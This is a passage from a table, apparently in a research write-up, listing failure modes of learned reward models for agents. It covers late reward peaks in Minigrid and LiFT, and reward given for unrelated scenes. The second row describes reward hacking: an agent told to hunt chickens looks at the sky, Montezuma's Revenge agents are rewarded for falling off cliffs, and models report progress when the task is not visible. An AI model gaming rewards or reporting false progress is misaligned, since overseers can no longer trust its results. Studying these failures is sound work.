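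| Late peak | LiFT's developers suspected late speech when rewards missed the decisive moment | Partly | Many Minigrid rewards came late, and time labels keep rising after success, but nobody has measured a regular delay |
| Reward for unrelated scenes | An agent told to hunt chickens looked at the sky | Yes | Agents in Montezuma's Revenge received rewards for falling off cliffs, and general models reported progress when the camera did not show the task |
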